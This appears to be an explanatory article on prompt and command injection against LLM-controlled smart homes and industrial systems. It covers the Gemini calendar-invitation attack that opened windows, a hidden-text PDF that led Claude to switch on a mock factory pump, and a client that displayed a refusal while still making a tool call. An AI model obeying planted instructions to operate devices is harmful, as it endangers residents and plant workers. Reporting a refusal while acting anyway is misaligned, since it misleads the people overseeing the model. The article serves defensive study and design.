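# Command injection and unauthorised commands when AI-written scripts control devices

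## How a model's text becomes a device command, and where it can go wrong

Command injection is an attack that gets a program to treat data as an extra or altered command. Attackers have used it against databases and web servers since the 1990s. It is now a risk for physical equipment too, because large language models (LLMs), AI models that generate text, write commands for lights, robots, industrial controllers, power grids and excavators. An LLM can also produce an unauthorised command, which is correctly formed but which no entitled person requested or permitted. If the receiving software carries out every command it receives, a malicious sentence in an email or a mistake by the model can open a door or move a machine.

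### From request to device

Suppose a resident asks a home assistant to make the bedroom warmer. The application combines this request with the developer's standing instructions, a list of the devices in the house, and perhaps today's calendar or an email the resident wants summarised. The combined text, called the prompt, is the LLM's only input. The LLM returns text that includes an action script, which is a sequence of device commands. Another program, the interpreter, turns each command into a message to a controller, the hardware or software that drives the physical device. The controller then opens the radiator valve.

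In some designs, a gate between the model and the controller decides whether to pass on a proposed command. Many systems have no gate because commands can reach the device without one.

On a robot, much of the other text in the prompt comes from the robot's surroundings. *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots built on the ROS 2 robotics framework, traces the route from words on a physical object, through the software that reads text in camera images, to motor commands. The attackers it considers put text in front of the camera, play sounds or fake the readings of the laser range sensor, all without touching the robot's software. The robot itself then writes the result into the prompt. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, likewise assumes that any channel feeding data to the model can carry an attack. It adds that when a robot depends on a model in the cloud, an attacker on the network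 can also alter the commands on their way back.

Action scripts take three usual forms. Free program code is the most flexible. The model writes in a general-purpose language such as Python, and a Python interpreter runs the result:

```
if not window.is_open("bedroom"):
    heating.set_target("bedroom", 21)
```

A script like this can test conditions, repeat steps and use several devices together. It can also do anything else the language allows, including deleting files or contacting another machine, so nobody can list every acceptable script in advance.

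A structured call gives up that freedom. The model fills in a fixed form, usually in JSON, a text notation for named fields:

```
{"name": "set_target", "arguments": {"room": "bedroom", "celsius": 21}}
```

Before a device moves, software can check the model's command against a specification. This check, called schema validation, tests whether the command has an allowed name and whether its fields have the right type, format and range. It cannot establish that anyone wanted the command. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) examines robot models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model. It describes hijacked JSON commands that contradict the user's request but look ordinary to the software that parses them. The hijacking worked only when the attacker's training examples matched the JSON format of the robot's commands.

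The third form is a line in the device's own command language, such as the G-code of machine tools and 3D printers. An imaginary heating controller might accept this:

```
SET bedroom 21
```

Structured calls now have a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, according to McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as database queries, web services or device functions. For each tool, the server publishes a name, a description and an input schema, which specifies the fields the tool expects. The assistant application gives this list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the fields. The application then sends the call to the server, which carries it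 out and returns a result.

The *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs and to control access, but only recommends that a human be able to refuse a call. How well this validation protects a device depends on what the tool's author put in the schema. The specification's own calculator example asks for two numbers and sets no limits on them, which is enough for a calculator, but a boiler would need limits. When a server rejects a value, it reports the error to the model in plain text so that the model can correct itself and try again. Anyone who builds a device server on this pattern therefore has to plan for several attempts in a row. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* argues that the July 2026 revision moved critical security duties from the protocol to developers and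 operators.

### Command injection

The standard definition of command injection comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of the flaws behind software vulnerabilities. Under *CWE-77*, a program has this weakness when it builds a command from outside input and fails to neutralise special elements that could change the command. The usual example is a semicolon, which in many command languages ends one command and starts the next. Someone who can put a semicolon into a field can add another command after it, which runs with the program's own privileges.

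The underlying cause is that the interpreter receives commands and data in one string and cannot distinguish them. Only punctuation separates the programmer's text from a stranger's, and the stranger can supply punctuation too. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the same fault in the old telephone network, where callers could control the switches by whistling because voices and control signals shared a line. AT&T fixed this by redesigning the switch, not by filtering whistles. From the 1980s, a system called SS7 carried the control signals on a separate channel.

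In SQL, the language of database queries, the equivalent is to send the database a query with blanks in it and send the values for the blanks separately. The database never reads the values as part of the query, so punctuation in them does nothing. For other command languages, MITRE similarly advises calling a library function instead of assembling a command string, or keeping the commands fixed. Where input has to go into a command, the program should accept only values on a known-good list. Searching for known-bad characters is a poor substitute, because the list of bad characters will almost certainly be incomplete.

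This entry is especially relevant to device makers because MITRE warns that many products have their own command languages, and that developers who are careful with operating-system commands may not realise these languages are vulnerable too. Its recorded cases include a device-management product that allowed injection of commands in the Tcl scripting language and an anti-spam product that allowed injection of commands for SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment.

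### Why model output counts as untrusted input

Text from an LLM calls for the same distrust as a form filled in by a stranger, even though the developer chose and installed the model. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers systems that pass model output to other components without enough validation. Because prompt input can steer what the model writes, passing its output straight on is similar to giving everyone who can influence the prompt indirect access to those components. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and validating its responses.

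The simplest example in the LLM05 entry is a program that passes model output to a function that executes text as code. Another example involves no attacker or trickery. A chat feature turns requests into database queries, and when a user asks it to delete every table, the software does so because nothing checks the query. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), which catalogues threats to LLM-driven robots, applies the entry to machinery. Under LLM05 it lists "Unsafe Plan Dispatch", in which a computer forwards the model's plans to the robot without checking speeds, waypoints or other parameters against a safe operating range.

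The label needs its year because OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 list in August. The new ranking, set out in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, puts Improper Output Handling tenth and data and model poisoning fifth. Excessive agency, the risk that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, rose from sixth to third. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that recorded incidents supply a quarter of the weight in the 2026 ranking and a community vote the rest, and that excessive agency rose so far because the two agreed. Prompt injection remains first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean cases reach the public databases.

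MITRE's AI working group wrote a matching entry, *CWE-1426*, in the summer of 2024. The entry covers products that use a generative AI component whose outputs nobody can directly control and that do not sufficiently check those outputs against the intended security, content or privacy policy. Its main design advice is to run the component in an untrusted or non-privileged space. It also warns that developers rely on input filters and the model's training, and overestimate how well both work.

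MITRE discourages analysts from assigning CWE-1426 to actual vulnerabilities. The entry may still change a good deal and people often misread it, but the more substantial reason is that many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection are ordinary injection flaws in which the hostile input arrives through a model. MITRE compares them to second-order SQL injection, where an attacker's text is stored harmlessly in a database until a later query uses it. It therefore asks analysts to look for the older weakness first: CWE-94 when software runs model output as code, CWE-116 when software fails to encode the output for its destination, and CWE-77 for most cases in which additional prompts enter the input or output. Some analysts assign CWE-1426 anyway. GCVE's *CWE-1426*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists three records that cite it, one of them for GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

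MITRE's advice is sound for anyone who has to repair something, because "this function executes text" points an engineer to a line of code and "the output was not validated" does not. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, matches OWASP's 2025 risks to CWE numbers. It ties improper output handling to flaws in encoding and decoding data, and excessive agency to missing authorisation and missing authentication. A better parser therefore won't fix a system that unlocks a door without checking who is allowed to unlock it.

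### A heating controller with three faults

A simplified example shows how the faults differ. A home controller runs both the heating and the front-door lock, and it reads plain text in which semicolons separate commands. The model supplies a room name and a temperature. A small program joins them into a line that starts with SET and sends it to the controller.

In fault (a), the room-name field contains a room, a semicolon, and then a second command. The program pastes the whole field into the command line, and the controller parses two commands instead of the intended one. In fault (b), the model sends a well-formed command to unlock the front door, though nobody asked for it. In fault (c), a resident asks for 72 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit (about 22 °C), and the model passes 72 to a device that expects Celsius.

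| Fault | Type check | Permission check | Range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Separator in the room name | Misses it if any text will do; catches it if only listed rooms will | Misses it before the line is split; can catch the second command afterwards | Misses it |
| (b) "Unlock door" that nobody requested | Misses it | Catches it if the assistant has no right to the lock, or needs a resident's confirmation | Misses it |
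| (c) 72 sent to a Celsius device | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the upper limit is 30 °C |

The type check on (a) blocks the injected text if the designer defines a room as one of bedroom, kitchen or hall, but not if a room can be any piece of text, because that allows the semicolon and everything after it. Some designs restrict the entire command in the same way, letting the model choose only from a fixed list. The permission check also has to apply to the commands that will actually run. If it is applied to the fields before the program joins them, it covers only a single SET command, which the resident is allowed to issue, but the controller then executes two commands.

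Fault (b) differs because the resident is allowed to unlock the door, so a check of that permission alone lets the door open. The check must also establish whether the resident requested the unlock now, which the controller cannot determine from the command. The system therefore needs a confirmation prompt, which works as long as people read it.

The range check on (c) works partly by luck. The room limits are 5 to 30 °C, or 41 to 86 °F, so any sensible Fahrenheit request is a number too high to pass as Celsius. Radiator water might run anywhere from 20 to 80 °C, and with those limits a value of 72 would pass whether it was meant as Celsius or Fahrenheit. In general, for limits of *a* to *b* degrees Celsius, the check catches every such mix-up only if 1.8*a* + 32 is greater than *b*. Otherwise, the command has to state its unit, and the gate has to check it.

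### Prompt injection is a different attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads for someone, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection changes the task the model carries out, whereas command injection changes how a later program parses the model's output.

Either failure can happen without the other. Researchers have used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant operate a smart home. An attack of that kind needs no malformed command, because the model issues a well-formed command for the wrong action. The reverse could happen if a resident had named a room "Study; guest room" in the heating app. The model would correctly copy the name, but the toy controller above would still split the line in two, even though nobody had deceived the model and there might be no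 attacker.

*Device Context Protocol* (2026), which proposes a protocol for small devices, reports an experiment that put injected instructions in front of an LLM that could call device functions. In 7 of the 160 calls that the software could parse, the model obeyed and called the function that reboots the device. In the other 153, it copied the hostile text into a field for the device's label. This is harmless if the device only displays the label, but if the device pastes the label into a command line, the call would put the attacker's text where command injection happens, even though the model had resisted the prompt injection.

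Security organisations disagree about how closely prompt injection is related to command injection. MITRE lists prompt injection, as CWE-1427, among the more specific forms of command injection. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A database engine treats queries and values differently, so developers can enforce the separation and fix the vulnerability. An LLM has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training a model to favour its developer's instructions, or marking which text is data, makes attacks less likely to work, but David C doubts that anything will remove the risk entirely.

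MITRE is right that the two attacks share a cause, which is that instructions and data arrive in one stream of text. But David C's point matters more to someone deciding what to build. The owner of the toy controller can remove fault (a) in an afternoon by sending the room name as a separate field that the controller never searches for semicolons, but no rearrangement of the prompt will remove fault (b). David C therefore emphasises deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and advises against using an LLM where the remaining risk is intolerable.

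### Validation, sandboxing and authorisation

Vendors and researchers often speak of the different safeguards outside the model as if they were interchangeable. Validation checks that a command has an allowed name, the right fields and values within limits, regardless of who sent it. Its rules are ordinary code, so the same input always gets the same result, which isn't guaranteed with an LLM.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and devices a program can reach. It matters most for free program code, where nobody can list the acceptable scripts beforehand. MITRE's advice to keep generative AI in a non-privileged space follows the same principle. If the toy system's script runs in a sandbox that can contact only the home controller, it can no longer read the resident's files or send them anywhere. It can still set the bedroom to 72 and unlock the door, because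 the same controller operates the lock. Moving the lock to a separate controller would protect the front door better than any refinement of the sandbox.

Authorisation is the check on whether this requester may have this action carried out now. It has to rely on something other than the command, because an attacker can write the same command. Similarly, under Model Context Protocol guidance, a handle (an identifier that a server gives out for something like an open session) is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights each time someone uses it. For example, knowing the heating schedule's identifier should not be enough to change the schedule.

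When an LLM sits between a person and a device, it is hard to say who requested a command. The assistant sends the command on the resident's behalf, but the idea may have come from whoever wrote the last email it read. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone with less authority gets it to use its own. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an LLM that processes someone's text keeps only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant with a stranger's email in its prompt could not control the heating, because the stranger has no right to.

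The rule would stop fault (b) wherever the unlock command originated in an email, without anyone having to detect the attack. It would also block a reasonable request from a resident, such as "read what the heating engineer sent and set the thermostat the way she suggests."

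## A calendar invitation that operated a smart home

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used the title of a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant open the windows, start the boiler and turn on the lights in an apartment. They ran the experiments on their own accounts and reported them to Google in February 2025.

### From the invitation to the window

Gemini works as a group of agents, each an LLM with its own tools. An orchestrator talks to the user, plans the work and starts the other agents, among them one for Google Calendar, one for Gmail and one for Google Home, the company's smart-home system. The window attack ran as follows:

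1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for the assistant in its title. This takes an ordinary computer and the victim's email address. Users can restrict whose invitations appear in their calendar, but the researchers expect that most never change the default.
2. The victim asks Gemini what is on the calendar.
3. The orchestrator starts the Calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns them. The invitation's title is now part of the text from which the orchestrator works.
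4. Gemini answers the question. Nothing in the home moves yet, because the planted text tells the assistant to wait for a later reply.
5. The victim says something like "thanks". The orchestrator follows the planted instructions and starts the Home agent, which opens the window.

Nassi and colleagues call this a half-click attack. The victim still has to check their calendar or email, but people do that several times a day anyway.

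### Why no check rejected the command

This is fault (b) from the heating example. Google Home received a well-formed command that the account was allowed to give, so neither schema validation nor a check on the account's permissions would have stopped it. According to Google's help page as of April 2026, a user who connects Google Home lets Gemini control the same homes and devices that the user's account can, including any added later.

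Gemini already had two barriers between agents. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's working text stayed private, so the orchestrator saw only its output. But the Calendar agent's output carried the attack to the orchestrator. The Calendar agent never needed access to the windows, because the orchestrator could start any other agent. The researchers point out that an attacker can gain more privileges this way than the agent that read the hostile text has.

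### Fourteen scenarios and their risk scores

Nassi and colleagues analysed 14 scenarios in five classes and demonstrated 11 of them. For phishing and the worm, they argued that the same technique would work. For disinformation, they relied on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The table gives their risk ratings before and after a set of proposed mitigations.

| Class | Scenario | Risk | Risk after mitigations |
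|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning (affects one session) | Offensive speech | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning (persists across sessions) | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse (the agent that read the text acts) | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation (another agent acts) | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
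| | Starting the boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation (another app on the phone acts) | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming the user's video | Critical | Medium |
| | Leaking meetings | Very high | Medium |
| | Leaking emails | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |

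The method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, and a matrix combines impact and likelihood. By the paper's definitions, the window attack scores 3 each for equipment, opportunity and preparation time, and 2 each for expertise, prior knowledge and user interaction. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as very likely. Its impact is critical because someone could photograph the resident through the open window. The researchers rate the danger of burglary one step lower, as severe.

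The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, but its own list puts 10 of 14 in that range, which is 71%. The 73% may come from counting video streaming twice, since the paper gives two delivery routes for it, one by calendar and one by email. That would make it 11 of 15, or 73%.

The reassessment assumes that the assistant's developer adds five safeguards together:

- Agents keep their contexts separate.
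- Heuristic rules check what goes into and comes out of each agent.
- The assistant runs a request with and without the outside data and asks the user if the results differ.
- The user confirms operations that involve outside data.
- The assistant limits how many tools or agents one request can set off.

Nassi and colleagues judge that, with the safeguards in place, an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs (the processors that run AI models), inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of work. This lowers the likelihood score to 7/6, or about 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the score to 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and return the window attack to high risk. These scores are judgements, because they did not attack an assistant that had the safeguards. Gemini was already keeping its agents' contexts separate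 when the attack worked.

### What Google changed

Google asked for 90 days to fix the problems. Its statement, which the paper prints in full, calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working, and lists three kinds of defence. Gemini now asks for explicit approval before potentially risky operations, including device control. It also removes suspicious links from its answers. Content classifiers, which are models that detect hostile instructions, filter what Gemini reads. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to confirm that the defences held, but it gives no success rates.

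Removing links does not protect the window, because that attack needs no link. The classifiers do apply, but they are probabilistic and can miss attacks. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Of Google's three defences, only confirmation requires a decision outside the model before a successful injection can operate the window.

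### Keeping sensitive devices out of reach

An injected command does nothing if the model has no way to carry it out. Google limited the model in this way when it brought home controls to the Gemini app in 2024. According to Google's notice, reproduced in Willison (2024), *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, the extension couldn't perform some actions on "gates, cameras, locks, doors, and garage doors" and gave the user a link to the Google Home app instead. It could still operate lights, climate control and window coverings.

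The examples did not include windows, which Nassi and colleagues were able to open. A list of forbidden devices, like a list of forbidden characters, can easily be incomplete.

The 2024 exclusion now depends on the product. In early 2025, 9to5Google reported that the Gemini app still opened the Google Home app for locks and cameras. The same year, a user posting as ElPell complained in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* that Gemini would no longer open a garage door by voice. But Gemini for Home, Google's newer voice assistant, accepts requests such as "lock the front door", according to Android Authority. Locking a door is safer than unlocking it, and the example does not show that the assistant would unlock the door as readily. Still, residents cannot assume that the exclusion covers every Google assistant in the house.

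The safer design limits the model to a list of permitted devices. Home Assistant, a popular open-source smart-home system, has an interface that lets a model send only predefined kinds of request, and only to devices the owner has exposed to it. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, wanted agents that could repair failed automations. They decided against the restricted interface because it excluded all administrative tasks, and gave their agents Home Assistant's broader programming interface instead.

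### Asking the user

Confirmation works well against this attack because nobody has to detect the hostile text. If Gemini asks "Open the bedroom window?" after the resident has said "thanks", the question is obviously out of place. Confirmation works equally well against a model's own mistakes.

Whether a confirmation question protects the resident depends partly on its wording. Ordinary software should write the question from the actual command, naming the device and the action. If the model writes it, text in the model's prompt can influence the wording, and the resident may approve something other than what the question describes. A vague question such as "Allow Google Home action?" can also lead the resident to approve an action they didn't intend. Even a clear question can fail if the attacker picks an action the resident might want, such as turning on the boiler on a cold evening.

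Frequent approval requests are the other problem. Willison describes user fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked for approval begin to say yes to everything. Willison's evidence is an anecdote about Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, so it does not establish how many requests a day are too many. Commands that cover several devices make it harder to decide how often to ask. Google's changelog for May 2026 lists an expanded ability to perform multiple actions in a single command. Asking about each action means more requests, but if the assistant asks once for the whole batch, the user could overlook one window among six lamps.

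Nassi and colleagues leave one proposed safeguard, a countdown with a cancel button, out of their risk reassessment because it puts the burden on the user. This is inconsistent with including three safeguards that also end by asking the user to confirm. Their lower risk figures therefore depend on users reading those requests.

A designer can limit the fatigue by asking only about actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, and only when outside text could have influenced the command. Checking for that influence requires software that tracks where each part of a command came from.

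### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps that record. It extends a two-LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives the content of emails or calendar entries. The quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

Willison's original design protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes cannot add a step, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker.

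CaMeL closes this gap in three stages. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before anything reads the untrusted data. A special interpreter then runs the program and tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short piece of ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. An email policy might allow a message only to an address the user already trusts, and ask the user about any other. CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, but they are labels inside one program, unlike the signed capability tokens that some device protocols use.

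The design also handles the request that David C's rule couldn't, to set the thermostat to the temperature suggested in the heating engineer's email. The privileged model writes a program that reads the email, has the quarantined model extract a temperature and sets the thermostat. A malicious email could still lead to a wrong temperature, so the policy should check that the value is in range or require the resident's approval. The email couldn't unlock the door, because the program has no line that does so.

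CaMeL has done well in security tests, but how much usefulness it loses varies a great deal. *AgentDojo* is a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. The comparison comes from a competitor and required an adapter between CaMeL and the test, so it may understate CaMeL's performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. They also found gaps in how it tracks data.

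*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, without any policies. CaMeL cut task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most of the failures came from fixing the plan in advance. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected in its data, whereas CaMeL's program can only follow branches that the privileged model wrote beforehand.

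### Would CaMeL have stopped the invitation?

For the question "What's on today?", the privileged model would write something like this simplified program:

```
events = calendar.get_events("today")
answer = quarantined_model("Summarise these events", events)
show_user(answer)
```

The invitation's title is inside `events`, so it can distort the summary, perhaps by adding spam or a phishing link, but it cannot add a fourth line of code that opens a window. CaMeL therefore prevents the spam and phishing scenarios only partly, if at all.

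The outcome then depends on what the privileged model sees when the resident says "thanks". If it sees only the resident's own words, it has no reason to write a program involving windows, and the attack fails. If the application also gives it the earlier conversation, it receives the summary, including any instructions carried over from the title. The tags would then be little help, because the command to open the window would be in the plan itself, which CaMeL trusts.

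Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that when agents call one another, earlier exchanges may contain text derived from untrusted data and should not enter the context of a later call. The same warning applies here, so CaMeL would have stopped the window attack provided that the assistant kept its own past answers away from the planner. That restriction makes conversation harder. A resident who says "move the second one to Friday" expects the assistant to know what it just listed, but the planner would have to refer to the list without reading it.

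Gemini's division into agents gives attackers another opening. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. They call this boundary laundering. A home assistant would run the same risk if its orchestrator pasted calendar text into a request to the Home agent.

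Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles the query with blanks that protects databases. The orchestrator sends its instruction in one field and the values in another, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the values. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and that stronger ones might succeed.

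### Wrong commands without an attacker

CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, but the request may be impossible to carry out, or the model may misread it. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 LLMs on such requests in 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Some requests were invalid because they asked for a device the room lacked or a function the device lacked, and the correct response to these was to report an error.

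GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a success rate of 0.0% on the 97 test instructions that covered several devices and were invalid in every part. It recognised some of the individual errors, but success required getting every part right. With four worked examples in the prompt, its success rate rose to 61.86%, and the best model with examples, o1-mini, reached 79.17%.

Mixed instructions, with some valid parts and some invalid, were harder still. The best success rate was 38.49%, from o3-mini with examples. Its F1 score on single operations, which combines the share of its commands that were right with the share of the right commands it gave, was 85.57%. A mixed instruction involved about six operations on average, and if each is right 85.57% of the time, all six are right about 39% of the time.

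Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested more recent models on a sample of the mixed instructions, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached an F1 score of 86.7%, or 88.6% with optimised prompts. By the same rough estimate, it would still get only about half of the instructions entirely right. *SMH-Bench* (2026) ran 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The models were fairly good at explicit commands and simple queries but unreliable at automations and ambiguous requests.

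A gate can easily catch many of these errors. Software that checks commands against a list of the devices in each room will reject one for an air purifier that isn't there. Some of the GPT-4o errors that Li and colleagues counted were only mistakes in formatting, such as a stray pair of quotation marks, and would have had no physical effect.

Checking that a command is valid doesn't catch one that is valid but wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks to lower a media player's volume by 3 from 28, and the model sets it to 20 instead of 25. The device and function exist, and 20 is within range. The resident will hear that mistake and correct it, but an oven might come on in an empty house without anyone noticing. Answering "Turn on the kitchen oven?" is little trouble for the resident if the assistant doesn't ask the same about every lamp.

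## An AI assistant with write access to an industrial control system

In July 2025, the security researcher veganmosfet, in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, described how a PDF attached to an email could make Claude, Anthropic's assistant, switch on a pump in an imaginary factory. The researcher used a real open-source MCP server that connects an AI application to Siemens WinCC, but linked it to a simple mock-up of WinCC instead of a working plant.

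WinCC is a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, software that operators use to monitor a plant and send it commands. It represents the plant as tags, which are named values such as a tank's temperature or whether a pump is on. When someone writes to a tag, WinCC normally passes the new value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that controls the pump. The MCP server let the assistant read and write tags.

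### How a request for a summary started a pump

The researcher presents the experiment as a story about an engineer who uses the Claude desktop application for plant work and office chores. The engineer receives an email with a PDF and asks Claude to summarise it. The visible text is an ordinary request for a salary review, but the PDF also contains an instruction to set the pump's tag to "true", written in tiny white letters on a white background. A person sees an empty space there, while the model receives the text whatever its colour. In the experiment, Claude responded by calling the server's write tool.

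The engineer saw a normal summary of the letter, followed by the name of the write tool. The application did not ask for approval because the engineer, tired of such requests, had clicked "always accept" for tag writes. The tool's name was therefore the only sign of the attack, and it appeared only once the call was under way and did not show which tag changed.

In the story, the pump damages several machines because it should never run in that phase of production. The engineer and the damage are fictional, but the researcher showed that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, called the write tool on the mock-up. The experiment tested one model and gave no success rate, so it shows that the attack route exists but provides little evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

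As with fault (b) in the heating example, a type or range check would have passed the command, because both of the pump tag's possible values are legitimate. The researcher found no bug in the MCP server and, like David C, blames the way LLMs mix data with instructions. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes assistants that combine private data, hostile content and a way to send data out. This attack needed only hostile content and the ability to act, because an attacker can start a pump without getting any data back.

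The researcher recommends read-only access by default, explicit confirmation of every action, and treating all emails, documents and logs as hostile. The engineer in the story had switched off confirmation. People tire of confirmation prompts in a control room just as they do in a smart home, so a plant needs checks that keep working after someone has clicked "always accept".

### Why the controller obeys

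Plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical processes. Much of it communicates through protocols that predate the internet's security problems, such as Modbus, a common protocol from 1979. A Modbus write specifies a device, a register (a numbered memory cell) and a value, but has no field for a user or a password. *ICSLure* (2025), a study that uses decoy controllers to attract attackers, notes that anyone can therefore forge a message and issue commands to the programmable logic controller (PLC).

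A secure variant of Modbus has existed since 2018, but *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) reports that few plants have adopted it, which is understandable because control equipment stays in service for so long. In February 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published interviews with operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food about why they still use insecure protocols. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, some said that upgrading a component can cost as much as the original. They also worried that signing messages would take too long for equipment whose protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and that an expired certificate could block a critical safety message. The last two worries are reasonable, because either problem could stop a working plant.

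In a plant with unprotected Modbus devices, the MCP server may be the only software that checks whether a write is permitted.

Signed messages would not have prevented the pump from starting either. A signature proves which device sent a command and that nobody altered it on the way. The hostile text in this attack went through the engineer's own MCP server, which the plant had good reason to trust and which would have correctly signed the command to start the pump.

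### What a tool server checks

In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built a set of MCP servers for industrial protocols and tested three of them, for Modbus, MQTT and OPC UA. The Modbus server has a setting that turns off all writes, and it rejects any value outside 0 to 65,535, the range a 16-bit register can hold. Without the range check, software that dropped the extra bits would turn a request for 70,000 into 4,464.

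Both safeguards worked every time in the tests, which totalled 870 runs and 2,820 tool calls. Xavier and colleagues ran the tests on one computer against simulated devices, with fixed scripts in place of an LLM, so the results measure the servers' reliability but not their resistance to a misled model.

The range check confirms that a value fits in the register, but not that it is safe for the plant. The simulated plant keeps its valve position and heater power in such registers. If a valve accepts positions from 0 to 100, a command to set it to 5,000 still passes. Once the write setting is on, every tool call has the same privileges. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the system lacks permissions for each user and tool, an audit log, secure connections to the devices, and human approval of safety-critical writes.

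The AI application could also check a call before passing it to the server. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four applications: Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, which the pump demonstration used. By default, all four ask the user to confirm each call, but they also offer an auto-run mode that skips confirmation. They did very little other checking. None confirmed that the tool the model had picked was still available. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked a suspicious call, but at other times it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway.

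When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always used the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. If an engineer had one server for a test rig and another for the production line, and both had a tool called "write_tag", a command meant for the test rig could go to the production line without any attacker involved. Li and Gao reported their findings to the makers of the applications.

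Li and Gao also tested whether hostile text in a tool's description or error messages could lead the model to misuse a second server's tools. With Claude Desktop, the attack succeeded in one of five runs when the text was in the description and in four of five when it was in an error message. They ran each setting only five times, to show that the attack was feasible, so these are not reliable success rates.

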